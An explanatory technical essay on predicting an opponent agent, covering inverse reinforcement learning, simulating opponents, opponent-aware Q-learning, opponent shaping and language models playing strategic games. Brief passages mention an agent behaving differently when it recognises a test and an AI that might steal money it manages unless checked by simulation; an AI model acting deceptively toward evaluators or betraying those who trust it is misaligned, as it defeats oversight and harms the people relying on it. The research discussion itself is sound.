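Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's reward function can be identified, up to an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour, by observing the agent under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies similar conditions for two or three agents that share a reward function. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them, but an analyst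 who can only watch the counterpart in one corridor can't make that choice.

If ambiguity remains, the analyst can keep it in the forecast. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on language models to produce a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. A wide distribution means that many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. Adversarial risk analysis needs this kind of distribution for the counterpart's random utility.

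Even an agent with known aims can be hard to predict, because an observer may not know what it believes about the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. Someone then deploys it on patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI's past behaviour is consistent with several beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage it sees in one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't rule out either choice. Predictions are easier when the new situation was common in the observed data.

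Two further problems make inference harder. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation does not recover the aims of an agent that may be irrational. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which undermines the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning.

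### Testing or running the agent itself

The maker of an AI agent may publish a specification, such as a rule that its robots yield to anything already in the lane. This can help the analyst rule out some opponent types. For a learned agent, however, the specification describes what the maker wanted, and training may have produced an agent that behaves differently.

The analyst could instead buy a robot of the same model and run trials in a mock corridor. A hundred trials would provide a hundred observations for the counting formula. Changing the corridor between trials would also help the analyst distinguish between explanations that fit the robot's behaviour in any one environment.

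An exact copy of the counterpart is even more useful. If the copy receives the same inputs as the real robot and makes no random choices, its action is the forecast. The analyst doesn't need to know the robot's collision loss *X*, its belief *r* about the analyst, or how it reasons. However, the analyst can apply a modelled utility to new situations without running the copy again.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some utility to learn the other's action before choosing a best response. It defines the value of this information as the first player's expected utility with a perfect prediction, minus their best expected utility without one. In the corridor, an analyst with a perfect prediction yields if the robot will push and pushes if it will yield, for an expected utility of 1 − 3*q*. At *q*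 = 0.40 this is −0.20, compared with −0.80 without the prediction, so running the copy is worth 0.60. At *q* = 0.10 it is worth only 0.20.

This calculation assumes that the possibility of being simulated does not change the counterpart's behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues analyse the case where it does. In their example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it steals the money, Alice loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Alice therefore keeps her money in the bank.

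Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a simulation. If the company always cooperated, she would stop paying for the test, and the company could then profit by stealing. In one equilibrium, the company steals 7% of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it. Trusting it without a test costs her an extra $7,000 on average, the same as the test, so she has no reason to prefer either. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the test cost only $1,000, the company would steal 1% of the time, but Alice would simulate just as often.

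Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation that takes few resources can make both players better off when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. It can also harm both players, as in another of their examples, where two business partners share profits and one of them protects their own savings with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the partnership would never begin.

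In the corridor, simulation can leave the analyst worse off. Suppose the analyst is paid to simulate the counterpart and so always does. If the counterpart's programmers know this, they can make their robot push, because the analyst will see the push coming and yield. The analyst then gets −2, and there is no longer an equilibrium in which the analyst gets through first. The effect is the same as letting the counterpart enter the lane first. If the analyst has to pay to simulate, that equilibrium remains, because an analyst who is sure that the counterpart will yield has no reason to simulate.

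Random choices also limit what simulation can reveal. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues assume that the simulator learns only the probability of each action. Suppose the analyst forecasts a 0.40 probability that the robot will push. If this is because 40% of robots always push and the rest always yield, simulation is worth 0.60. If every robot pushes at random 40% of the time, and the analyst already knows this, simulation is worth nothing.

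In a trust game like Alice's, this kind of simulation no longer helps. The simulated player can cooperate just often enough to make trust worthwhile, which leaves the simulator with no profit to cover the cost of checking. Simulation can still help both players if the simulator can also choose partial trust, because the simulated player then has to cooperate more often to earn full trust.

Simulating a rival can also be difficult in practice, because the rival may refuse to share its code, provide a false version or change it afterwards. The rival must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real meeting, which Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable.

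### Finding out which input matters

An analyst without a copy of the counterpart still has to rely on estimated ranges. *Sensitivity analysis* tests how much the advice depends on them. With *X* from 2 to 6 and *r* from 0 to 1, the forecast is 0.40 and the analyst should yield. The table shows how far each end of a range must move, with everything else unchanged, before the forecast falls below one third.

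| Input | Original value | Advice changes to "push" |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest collision loss | 2 | Above 2.6 |
| Highest collision loss | 6 | Above 7.7 |
| Lowest value of *r* | 0 | Above 0.10 |
| Highest value of *r* | 1 | Never |

The advice is fragile, since three of the four limits could easily be wrong by that much. To decide which input to investigate, the analyst can calculate how much knowing each one exactly would help. An analyst who learned *X* would push if it was above 4, and would average −0.69 instead of −0.80. One who learned *r* would push if it was above about 0.43, and would average −0.44. Learning *r* would therefore improve the average about three times as much as learning *X*. Learning both would improve it by 0.60, the same as running a perfect copy, because *X* and *r* together determine the counterpart's action.

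The analyst should also test the assumption that the inputs are independent. Ríos Insua and colleagues warn that an attacker's costs and benefits are often related. In the corridor, robots that are expensive to repair might expect others to make way for them. Suppose *X* falls steadily from 6 to 2 as *r* rises from 0 to 1. The ranges are the same as before, but the forecast drops from 0.40 to 0.25, so the analyst should push.

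Greater uncertainty can move a forecast toward 0.5 or away from it. In the formula that Gomez and colleagues use for adversarial risk analysis, the forecast approaches 0.5 as the analyst becomes less certain. In the corridor, a wider range for *X* moved the forecast further from 0.5.

### Acting on a range of forecasts

When the analyst can't justify choosing one distribution over another, a *robust* version of the method keeps a set of plausible distributions and calculates a forecast from each. If all the forecasts are on the same side of one third, the analyst doesn't have to choose a distribution. Bellot and colleagues use a similar standard to predict an agent's behavior. They rule out an action only if some alternative is better under every world model that fits the evidence.

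If the forecasts fall on both sides, the analyst needs another rule. The analyst could choose the action with the highest expected utility under its least favourable forecast, or minimise the largest possible *regret*, the expected utility lost by not choosing the best action for the forecast that turns out to be right. The three ranges for *r* considered earlier give forecasts from 0.10 to 0.71. At worst, yielding has an expected utility of −1.42 and pushing has one of −2.54. The largest regret is 0.71 for yielding and 1.12 for pushing, so the analyst should yield under either rule.

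The rules can also favour different choices. If the forecasts run from 0.05 to 0.45, the worst expected utility is −0.90 for yielding and −1.25 for pushing, which favours yielding. But the largest regret is 0.85 for yielding and 0.35 for pushing, which favours pushing. Yielding has the larger regret because it gives up a likely gain if the counterpart is almost certain to make way. The analyst then has to decide whether avoiding a bad result matters more than not missing a good one.

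## Forecasting an agent trained by reinforcement learning

So far, the counterpart in the corridor has chosen its moves in a fixed way, even if the analyst did not know what that way was. But two trained robots that meet every day may both still be learning, each partly from the other's moves. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) adapted adversarial risk analysis to this situation. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) developed the method further, and its 2026 revision tests the method against several newer learning algorithms.

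### How a second learner upsets Q-learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. *Q-learning* is a common form in which the agent keeps a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*). Each value estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the value part of the way toward what it has just experienced:

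*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries a random one in case the values in the table are wrong.

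The table does not include the other agent's action. This is harmless if the counterpart's behaviour never changes, because the values then reflect how it behaves on average. But suppose the analyst's robot has only met robots that yield, so its table shows 1 for pushing and 0 for yielding, and the counterpart then starts to push at every meeting.

With a learning rate of 0.1, no random actions and no weight on later rewards, the first collision lowers the value of pushing from 1 to 0.5. The third lowers it to −0.36, so the robot tries yielding. Yielding gives a reward of −2 each time, so its value also falls, and the robot soon goes back to pushing. It collides nine times in 34 meetings before it settles on yielding. If the counterpart is learning too, it may have changed its behaviour again by then.

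### Adding the counterpart's action to the table

The standard model behind Q-learning, a *Markov decision process*, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Gallego and colleagues add an opponent to get a *threatened Markov decision process*, which has six parts, (*S*, *A*, *B*, *T*, *R*, *p*):

- *S* is the set of states, *A* the analyst's actions and *B* the counterpart's actions;
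- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- *R* gives the distribution of the analyst's reward, given the same three things;
- *p*(*b* | *s*) is the analyst's probability that the counterpart will take action *b* in state *s*.

The last part is the forecast distribution from adversarial risk analysis, which can now differ from state to state. The analyst's table also gets an entry for each pair of actions. After each move, the analyst sees what the counterpart did and updates the matching entry:

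*Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*) + α [*r* + γ max Σ *p*(*b*′ | *s*′) *Q*(*s*′, *a*′, *b*′)].

The sum is over the counterpart's possible next actions *b*′, and the maximum is over the analyst's next actions *a*′. To choose an action, the analyst averages the entries with the forecast:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*b* | *s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*).

In the corridor, if only the immediate reward counts, the four entries settle at the four payoffs. The averages are then −2*q* for yielding and 1 − 5*q* for pushing, as in the original calculation. If the counterpart changes its behaviour, the entries stay correct, so the analyst only has to change the forecast.

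The simplest forecast uses the counting formula for non-strategic opponents. This makes the analyst a level-1 learner, because the formula treats the counterpart as level 0. But a long record makes the forecast slow to change. If the counterpart has yielded 100 times and then starts to push, an analyst with starting counts of 1 collides 50 times before the forecast rises above one third. The ordinary Q-learner needed only nine collisions.

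Gallego and colleagues solve this with a *forget factor* λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new observation, the analyst multiplies all the counts by λ. With their value of 0.8, the counts never total much more than 5, so the forecast mostly reflects the last five or so meetings. After a long run of yielding, the counts are about 0 for pushing and 5 for yielding. One push changes them to 1 and 4, which makes the forecast probability of a push 0.20. A second push changes them to 1.8 and 3.2 and raises the forecast to 0.36, so the analyst yields after two collisions instead of 50.

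The disadvantage is that the analyst also reacts to chance. If the robot pushes at random 20% of the time, the analyst should always push, but an analyst who uses this forget factor will yield whenever the robot happens to push twice in a row.

Keeping separate counts for each state can take too much memory when there are many states. Gallego and colleagues therefore suggest *Bloom filters*, compact data structures that can approximately count how often the opponent took each action in each state.

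The state can also include what both sides did last time. Gallego and colleagues tested this in 2018 with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The opponent played *tit-for-tat*, copying the learner's previous move. A level-1 learner without memory led the opponent to defect, while one that remembered the last pair of moves learned to cooperate. In the corridor, an analyst would need the same kind of memory to learn that a counterpart retaliates.

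### Modelling the counterpart as a learner

A level-2 learner assumes that the counterpart is itself a level-1 learner, which counts the analyst's moves and responds to them. The analyst therefore keeps two tables, *Q*₂ for their own values and *Q*₁ for an estimate of the counterpart's. After each meeting, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Record the state, both actions, both rewards (*r*_A for the analyst and *r*_B for the counterpart) and the next state.
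2. Update the counterpart's table with *r*_B. This is the same update as before with the roles reversed, so the forecast inside it is the frequency of the analyst's own past moves.
3. Turn the counterpart's table into a forecast. The counterpart takes the action with the highest value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise chooses at random.
4. Update the analyst's table with *r*_A and the new forecast.

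Suppose the analyst has pushed in half of the meetings so far, and both tables contain the correct payoffs. The counterpart's table then gives −1 for yielding and −1.5 for pushing, so the analyst predicts that it will yield unless it chooses at random. With ε = 0.1, the forecast probability of a push is 0.05, because half of the random choices are pushes. The analyst's expected utility is 0.75 for pushing and −0.10 for yielding, so the analyst should push.

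A level-3 learner adds a third table, and each higher level adds another. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the level. In Gallego and colleagues' two-action games, a set of runs took about 11 seconds for an ordinary Q-learner and 35 seconds for a level-3 learner.

However, the level-2 algorithm never compares its forecast with the counterpart's actual moves. Those moves only determine which entries of the counterpart's estimated table the analyst updates. If the analyst keeps pushing, the table will keep showing that the counterpart should yield, so the forecast stays at 0.05 even if the counterpart pushes at every meeting.

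### Counting correct predictions

Gallego and colleagues address this problem by keeping several opponent types and comparing their predictions with what happens. Each type's count goes up by one whenever the type predicts the counterpart's action correctly. The analyst weights each type's forecast by that type's share of the total count.

Unlike exact Bayesian updating, this rule ignores how probable each type made the observed action. Suppose one type pushes 10% of the time and another 40%, and the analyst starts with equal counts for both. If each type's prediction is its most likely action, both predictions are always to yield, so the counts stay equal. The forecast probability of a push stays at 0.25, and the analyst keeps pushing. If the counterpart pushes 40% of the time, this reduces the analyst's expected payoff by 0.2 per meeting. With exact Bayesian updating, eight pushes in 20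 meetings would raise the probability of the 40% type from 0.5 to 0.998.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies both ways of learning about types. Its *product posterior* is exact Bayesian updating for an opponent whose type never changes. Its *sum posterior* is close to Gallego and colleagues' rule, but it adds the probability of the observed action under that type instead of a full point for a correct prediction.

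They prove that the product posterior eventually predicts a fixed opponent correctly if the analyst gives the true type a positive probability at the start. The sum posterior has no such guarantee. For example, suppose one type always yields, another yields half the time and pushes otherwise, and the counterpart is the first type. Each meeting adds 1 to the first type's weight and 0.5 to the second's, so after normalization the weights settle at 2/3 and 1/3. The forecast probability of a push then settles at 1/6, although the counterpart never pushes.

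The product posterior fails if the opponent changes type. Suppose a counterpart switches at random between a program that always pushes and one that always yields. Once the analyst has seen both actions, the product posterior gives each type a probability of zero, and the forecast is undefined. With the sum posterior, the analyst would instead learn how often the counterpart uses each program. A product posterior that gives each type a small chance of error is therefore better for a fixed opponent, while the sum posterior is safer if the opponent may switch types.

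Even correct predictions may not reveal which type the analyst faces. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that cooperate as long as the other player does. If the other player defects, one type has a 10% chance of defecting forever and the other has a 50% chance. A player who always cooperates will predict both types perfectly but never learn how risky it would be to defect.

### Friend or foe

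Gallego and colleagues first tested their learners on the *friend or foe* task, from a 2017 collection of safety tests for reinforcement learning. An agent chooses between two identical boxes, one with a reward of 50 and the other with −50. An adversary keeps a running average of the agent's past choices, weighted toward recent ones, and puts the 50 in the box the agent has been choosing less. In the simplest version, the agent just picks a box 5,000 times in a row.

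| Learner | Approximate average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | −20 |
| Level 1, with a forget factor of 0.8 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 40 |

The ordinary learner does badly because the box it comes to prefer soon becomes the wrong one. The level-1 learner avoids this loss but averages 0, as would an agent that tossed a coin. Only the level-2 learner exploits the adversary, by predicting which box the adversary will use next.

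Gallego and colleagues conclude that their method still works when the model of the opponent is wrong, because the adversary in this test was not a Q-learner. But the model was nearly right, since a level-1 learner with rewards opposite to the agent's would also track the agent's choices and favour the neglected box. The test therefore shows only that the method tolerates a small error in the model.

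When two level-2 learners played each other, however, each chose either box about half the time and averaged 0, as in the game's Nash equilibrium. A level-3 learner beat a level-2 adversary but failed against a level-1 adversary, because it overestimated the adversary's level of reasoning by one. This is the same kind of error as misjudging the counterpart's level by one in the corridor.

Averaging over types solved the problem. An agent that modeled both level-1 and level-2 adversaries soon gave most of the weight to the correct model and earned positive rewards. Here the correct type was among those the agent modeled, but the agent also earned positive rewards in a further test where the adversary used the running average again and neither model was exactly right.

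In that further test, the agent also had to walk through a room to reach a box, and each step reduced its reward by 1. Gallego and colleagues used the same room to test how a level-2 learner's settings affect its average reward. The reward hardly changed with the learning rates, but it depended heavily on how often the agent acted at random at the start. The average was about 15 when 50% of the first actions were random, 41 to 43 at 10%, and 46 to 49 at 1%.

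In another test, a level-1 learner faced two attackers at once. It had to divide two units of resources among three sites, and it did better than an ordinary Q-learner. But both attackers followed the same rule and always attacked the same site, so the test was not much harder than one with a single attacker.

### The corridor against other learning algorithms

Gallego and colleagues also ran repeated games with the same payoffs as the corridor. In the 2018 version, two ordinary Q-learners never settled into a stable pattern. When a level-1 learner faced an ordinary Q-learner, they settled into a pattern in which the level-1 learner pushed and the other yielded. Each result came from ten simulations of 20,000 meetings.

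A harder opponent was *WoLF-PHC* ("win or learn fast" policy hill-climbing), an algorithm by Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso. It learns values as in Q-learning and gradually raises the probability of choosing the action with the highest value. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it also compares its current policy with the average of its past policies. It learns quickly when the current policy is doing worse than the average and slowly when it is doing better.

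Slow learning makes an agent easier for others to predict, which helps both sides settle on stable policies. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), WoLF-PHC, which varies its learning rate, reached the Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, but the same algorithm without the variable rate did not. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), the approach aims to settle on a stable policy and, if the other players also settle, to find a best response to them. These aims don't determine which robot gets through the corridor first.

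The most recent opponents use *opponent shaping*: they choose actions to steer what the other agent learns. An ordinary learner improves its policy against the opponent's current policy. LOLA, the 2018 algorithm that introduced opponent shaping, instead improves its policy against the one the opponent will have after its next learning step. That step depends on LOLA's own behaviour, so LOLA can adjust its behaviour to change what the opponent learns.

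*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler model of the opponent. It assumes the opponent is a Q-learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. LOQA makes the opponent choose an action less often by making that action less rewarding.

Suppose the analyst's robot in the corridor is a Q-learner of this kind and the counterpart pushes with probability *r*. The robot values yielding at −2*r* and pushing at 1 − 5*r*, so it pushes with probability 1/(1 + e^(3*r* − 1)). This probability is 0.73 if the counterpart never pushes and 0.12 if it always does.

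A counterpart that saw the analyst's robot push half the time, and assumed this would continue, would yield. A shaper instead compares how each of its own policies would turn out once the analyst's robot has learned from it. Always yielding would give the shaper −1.46 per meeting and always pushing would give it 0.40, so it keeps pushing, despite the early collisions, until the analyst's robot learns to give way.

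The table shows how Gallego and colleagues' learners did against both algorithms, with the analyst's payoff per meeting once play settled.

| Analyst | Against WoLF-PHC | Against LOQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | Not reported | Analyst yields, −2 |
| Level 1 | Analyst yields, −2 | Analyst yields, −2 |
| Level 2 | Analyst pushes, 1 | Both push, −4 |
| Averaging over types | Not reported | Analyst yields, −2 |

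The level-2 learner does well against WoLF-PHC because it predicts that its counterpart will yield and keeps pushing until the counterpart does. It also has more information, since it observes both robots' rewards while WoLF-PHC uses only its own. LOQA also observes both robots' rewards, and it does not yield. The level-2 learner still predicts that LOQA will yield, so the two robots collide repeatedly.

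The type-averaging learner yields because it finds that LOQA always pushes. Gallego and colleagues point out that −2 is the best possible payoff against such an opponent. But the ordinary Q-learner also ends up with −2, so modelling the opponent here only avoids a loss that a level-2 model would have caused. LOQA gets 1 at each meeting, as it would against a robot that doesn't model it.

Gallego and colleagues conclude that no fixed level is best and that the analyst should choose between models as play goes on. The results support the first conclusion. The evidence for the second would be stronger if the type-averaging learner had also faced WoLF-PHC. Against that opponent, the analyst has to keep pushing to get a payoff of 1, and a learner that gives way too easily would lose that advantage.

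LOQA behaves much less aggressively in Aghajohari and colleagues' own tests. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat. In the *Coin Game*, two agents collect coins on a grid, and each is penalised when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOQA agents scored an average of 0.3 against each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate.

In both of those tests, LOQA's policy could depend on the previous moves, so it could reward cooperation and punish defection. The version that Gallego and colleagues used in the corridor game had no memory and could only choose how often to push, so it could not offer to take turns. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a shaper with memory would treat the analyst.

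The corridor results were similar with POLA, which Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. POLA fixes a flaw in LOLA, whose learning updates can differ between two neural networks that behave identically but have different internal weights. This is a serious problem if the shaper can observe only its opponent's behaviour. POLA limits how much each agent's behaviour changes in a learning step, so the internal weights make no difference in principle. In Gallego and colleagues' test, POLA estimated the analyst's policy from past play.

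A meeting in the corridor game lasts only one move. When an encounter has many steps, knowing the opponent's type may not be enough. In the simulated chases by Kalanther and colleagues, the reward-trained program did 11.2% better than the best program that identified the evader's level. The researchers also told pursuers the evader's true level partway through a chase. When they did this late enough, pursuers that switched to the matching response did worse than the reward-trained program, which was never told the level. The matching responses had been trained only on chases played from the start, so they could be poor choices in the positions the pursuers had reached by then.

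### Matching pennies against MBOM

The other algorithm in the 2026 revision, *model-based opponent modelling* (MBOM), has the analyst's role of trying to forecast the opponent. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) first train an agent against many different opponents. From this experience, the agent learns a simulator of the environment and a level-0 model of how opponents act.

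In a new encounter, the agent uses the simulator to work out the opponent's best response to its own policy. It adjusts the level-0 model toward that response to get a level-1 model, and can repeat this to get higher-level models. It then mixes the models, using Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that better fit the opponent's recent actions. Older observations gradually lose their influence, much as they do with a forget factor.

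Yu and colleagues tested MBOM against three kinds of opponent. A *fixed* opponent never changes its policy, a *naive learner* keeps learning from its rewards, and a *reasoning learner* also predicts the agent's actions and responds to them. As a goalkeeper in simulated football, MBOM won 60%, 51% and 64% of the time against these opponents. The next best method won 44%, 37% and 31%.

Gallego and colleagues compared MBOM with their type-averaging learner in repeated matching pennies. The table shows the agent's average payoff per round.

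| Opponent | Type averaging | MBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Naive learner | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Reasoning learner | 0.86 | 0.14 |

An average of 0.86 means the agent predicted the opponent's coin correctly 93% of the time. MBOM's average of 0.14 corresponds to 57%. An ordinary Q-learner gained nothing against any of the three.

The large difference against the reasoning learner depends partly on that opponent. No agent can average more than 0 against an opponent that chooses by tossing a fair coin, so the reasoning learner must have been very predictable. The type-averaging learner was well prepared for an opponent that predicts and responds, because one of its two models was of a level-1 opponent, which responds to the agent's past choices.

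The comparison also left out much of what MBOM was designed for. Gallego and colleagues describe matching pennies as MBOM's own test, but the 2021 version of Yu and colleagues' paper uses four larger games, including the football task. There, MBOM had to learn its simulator and first trained against 200 opponents, whereas the rules of matching pennies are simple enough to write down exactly. The simple method's better result in matching pennies therefore doesn't show that it would also do better at football.

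### A proof for opponents that do not change

Gallego and colleagues prove that their update rule converges to the same correct table whatever values the analyst starts with. Applying a full round of updates to any two tables shrinks the largest difference between their entries to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.8, a difference of 50 falls below 1 within 18 rounds.

The proof assumes that the counterpart's policy is *stationary*, meaning it doesn't change over time, and that the analyst knows it or has a good estimate of it. If the policy changes, the correct values can change too, so the proof doesn't cover a counterpart that is still learning, which was the reason for changing Q-learning.

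Gallego and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They answer that the forget factor, the higher levels and the averaging over types are meant to handle changing opponents, and that these work in the experiments. The experiments show this for several opponents, but there is no guarantee for others. Even convergence would not ensure a good outcome, since the level-2 learner and LOQA settled into a stable pattern of colliding at every meeting.

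### Seeing the counterpart's rewards

The level-2 algorithm uses the counterpart's reward after every move. In the friend-or-foe task, where the agent didn't see this reward, Gallego and colleagues assumed it was the opposite of the agent's own. They also tried rewards of 1 and −1, and of 1 and 0, with similar results. In each case, though, the adversary gained when the agent lost.

Either way, the analyst has much of the information that the method is supposed to work without. If the analyst could see the counterpart's rewards in the corridor, a single collision would reveal its loss *X*, and the analyst would no longer need a distribution for it. Assuming instead that the counterpart's rewards are the opposite of the analyst's would be a mistake there, because the analyst would always yield.

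This still assumes much less than common knowledge. The level-2 analyst sees the counterpart's rewards, but the counterpart does not need to know the analyst's, and neither needs to know what the other knows. A level-1 learner doesn't need the counterpart's rewards, because it only counts actions.

Gallego and colleagues reply that in security work, defenders can usually find out afterwards what an attacker did and how much damage it caused, for example from intrusion logs or forensic evidence. They add that an analyst with incomplete or delayed information could switch to a forecast that accounts for those gaps and delays, without changing the rest of the algorithm. General models of games with hidden information exist, but solving them takes too much computation except in very small cases.

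The reply is more convincing for actions than for rewards. The analyst can learn from a log that an attacker stole a file, but not how much the attacker valued it. Likewise, the analyst can see the dent in the other robot, but not what the collision cost its owner in repairs, delays and lost customers.

The analyst could restore the missing uncertainty with the method's own tools, for example by running several level-2 models, each with a different value of *X*, and treating them as separate opponent types. This would be closer to the random utilities of adversarial risk analysis, and computing time would grow only in proportion to the number of models. Gallego and colleagues did not test this in their experiments.

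### Small games

Most of the experiments involve one repeated choice between two actions, which makes averaging over types look more reliable than it might be elsewhere. If two types predict different actions in a two-action game, one of them is always right, so the analyst can quickly recognise an opponent that always takes the same action. With ten actions, every type could be wrong, and the counts would then stay the same.

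Gallego and colleagues respond to concerns about size by arguing that the method also works when a formula replaces the table. They tested this on a five-by-five grid where two players race to collect two coins. A full table for an ordinary Q-learner would need about 1.6 million entries, while a linear formula needed 400 numbers. A level-2 learner that used such a formula collected more than an ordinary Q-learner. A neural network gave no significant improvement over the linear formula, so the test does not show how the method would perform in a task that needs a large network.

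They also accept that Q-learning is a poor fit for some problems. It picks the action with the highest value, which is awkward when actions vary continuously, as a robot's speed does. Picking this way is also a disadvantage when the best policy is to choose at random, as it is against a strong opponent in matching pennies. They suggest combining their forecasts with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, but leave this for future work. These methods need more data from recent play, which is harder to get when the opponent keeps changing.

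Gallego and colleagues suggest that an analyst who doesn't know which level to use should start low, try the next level up for a while, and keep it if the rewards improve. In the corridor, trying level 2 would gain 3 per meeting against WoLF-PHC once the counterpart started to yield, but would lose 2 per meeting against LOQA for as long as the trial lasted. A short trial limits this loss but may end before a slow learner starts to yield.

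## How well language-model agents fit the opponent models

The counterpart's program could also be a large language model. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. It works as an agent when another program sends it a description of the situation and carries out the action it writes back.

Adversarial risk analysis usually assumes that the counterpart has a utility, forms beliefs about its opponent and acts on them. Researchers tested all three assumptions in 2025 and 2026, mostly by having language models play small games.

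### Multiplying every payoff

If an agent maximises expected utility, multiplying all its utilities by the same positive number does not change its choices. If every payoff in the corridor were ten times larger, yielding would be worth −20*r* to the counterpart and pushing would be worth 10 − 50*r*, so it would still push only when *r* is below 1/3.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way. Each of five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The prompt gave penalties to minimise: 2 each if both cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the cooperator. The researchers multiplied these penalties by one of ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran the games in five languages and recorded 10,000 games and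 200,000 decisions.

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

When the researchers shuffled the scale labels at random, differences this large almost never appeared. The direction of the effect also differed between models. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. The average over all five models varies by only 15 percentage points and does not match any one model's behavior. Within each model, the effect was about twice as large in some languages as in others.

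This contradicts expected utility if the stated penalties are the model's utilities, but its utility may also include something that does not grow with the penalties. For example, suppose the robot in the corridor loses a fixed 0.5 in utility whenever it pushes. At the original scale it pushes when *r* is below 1/6, and with payoffs ten times larger it pushes when *r* is below about 0.32. A fixed loss from defecting should likewise make a model defect more as the stakes rise, but Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano became more cooperative.

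The prompt also told each model either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish at every scale.

One possible explanation is that some models read the penalties as rewards. The cooperative action would then always give its player more, so a selfish model would choose it. The mistake is easy to make. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) listed the same table's 10 as the best payoff in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, a forerunner of the study. Han and colleagues checked that they had scored the actions correctly, but not that the models understood the game. A model that misreads the table might still maximise a utility, but the analyst would not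 think to draw that utility.

Larger payoffs seem to affect models' behavior less than fractional ones. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) multiplied the payoffs of a one-round prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10. The five models, which wrote out their reasoning before choosing, behaved much as before. Han and colleagues likewise found that most of the change in behavior came at or below the original payoff scale.

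An analyst testing a language model should therefore write the payoffs in the units and language the counterpart's owner uses. If the analyst doesn't know which units or language those are, they are another uncertain input to the forecast, even though the standard theory treats units as irrelevant.

### From beliefs to actions

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separated what a model expects of its opponent from whether it responds well to that expectation. They had eight models play three games: the money-request game with 11 to 20 shekels, a game with six unlabelled actions per player, and the beauty contest. In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to a set fraction of the average wins.

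Once told how many steps ahead the opponent reasoned, most models found the best response even at fairly deep levels. They did worse in the beauty contest, largely because of arithmetic errors.

When the prompt did not specify a depth of reasoning, the models still stopped at a limited depth. Across 100 trials of the beauty contest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 most often stopped at level 3, DeepSeek V3 at level 4 and o3-mini at level 9. The models also predicted different play for humans than for other AI systems. In more complex settings, they sometimes replaced step-by-step reasoning with rules of thumb that differed from model to model.

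Level-k forecasts assume this behaviour, but neighbouring levels make opposite moves in the corridor, so DeepSeek's two models would too. Their levels may also differ between the beauty contest and the corridor. All eight models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so they are old by December 2026.

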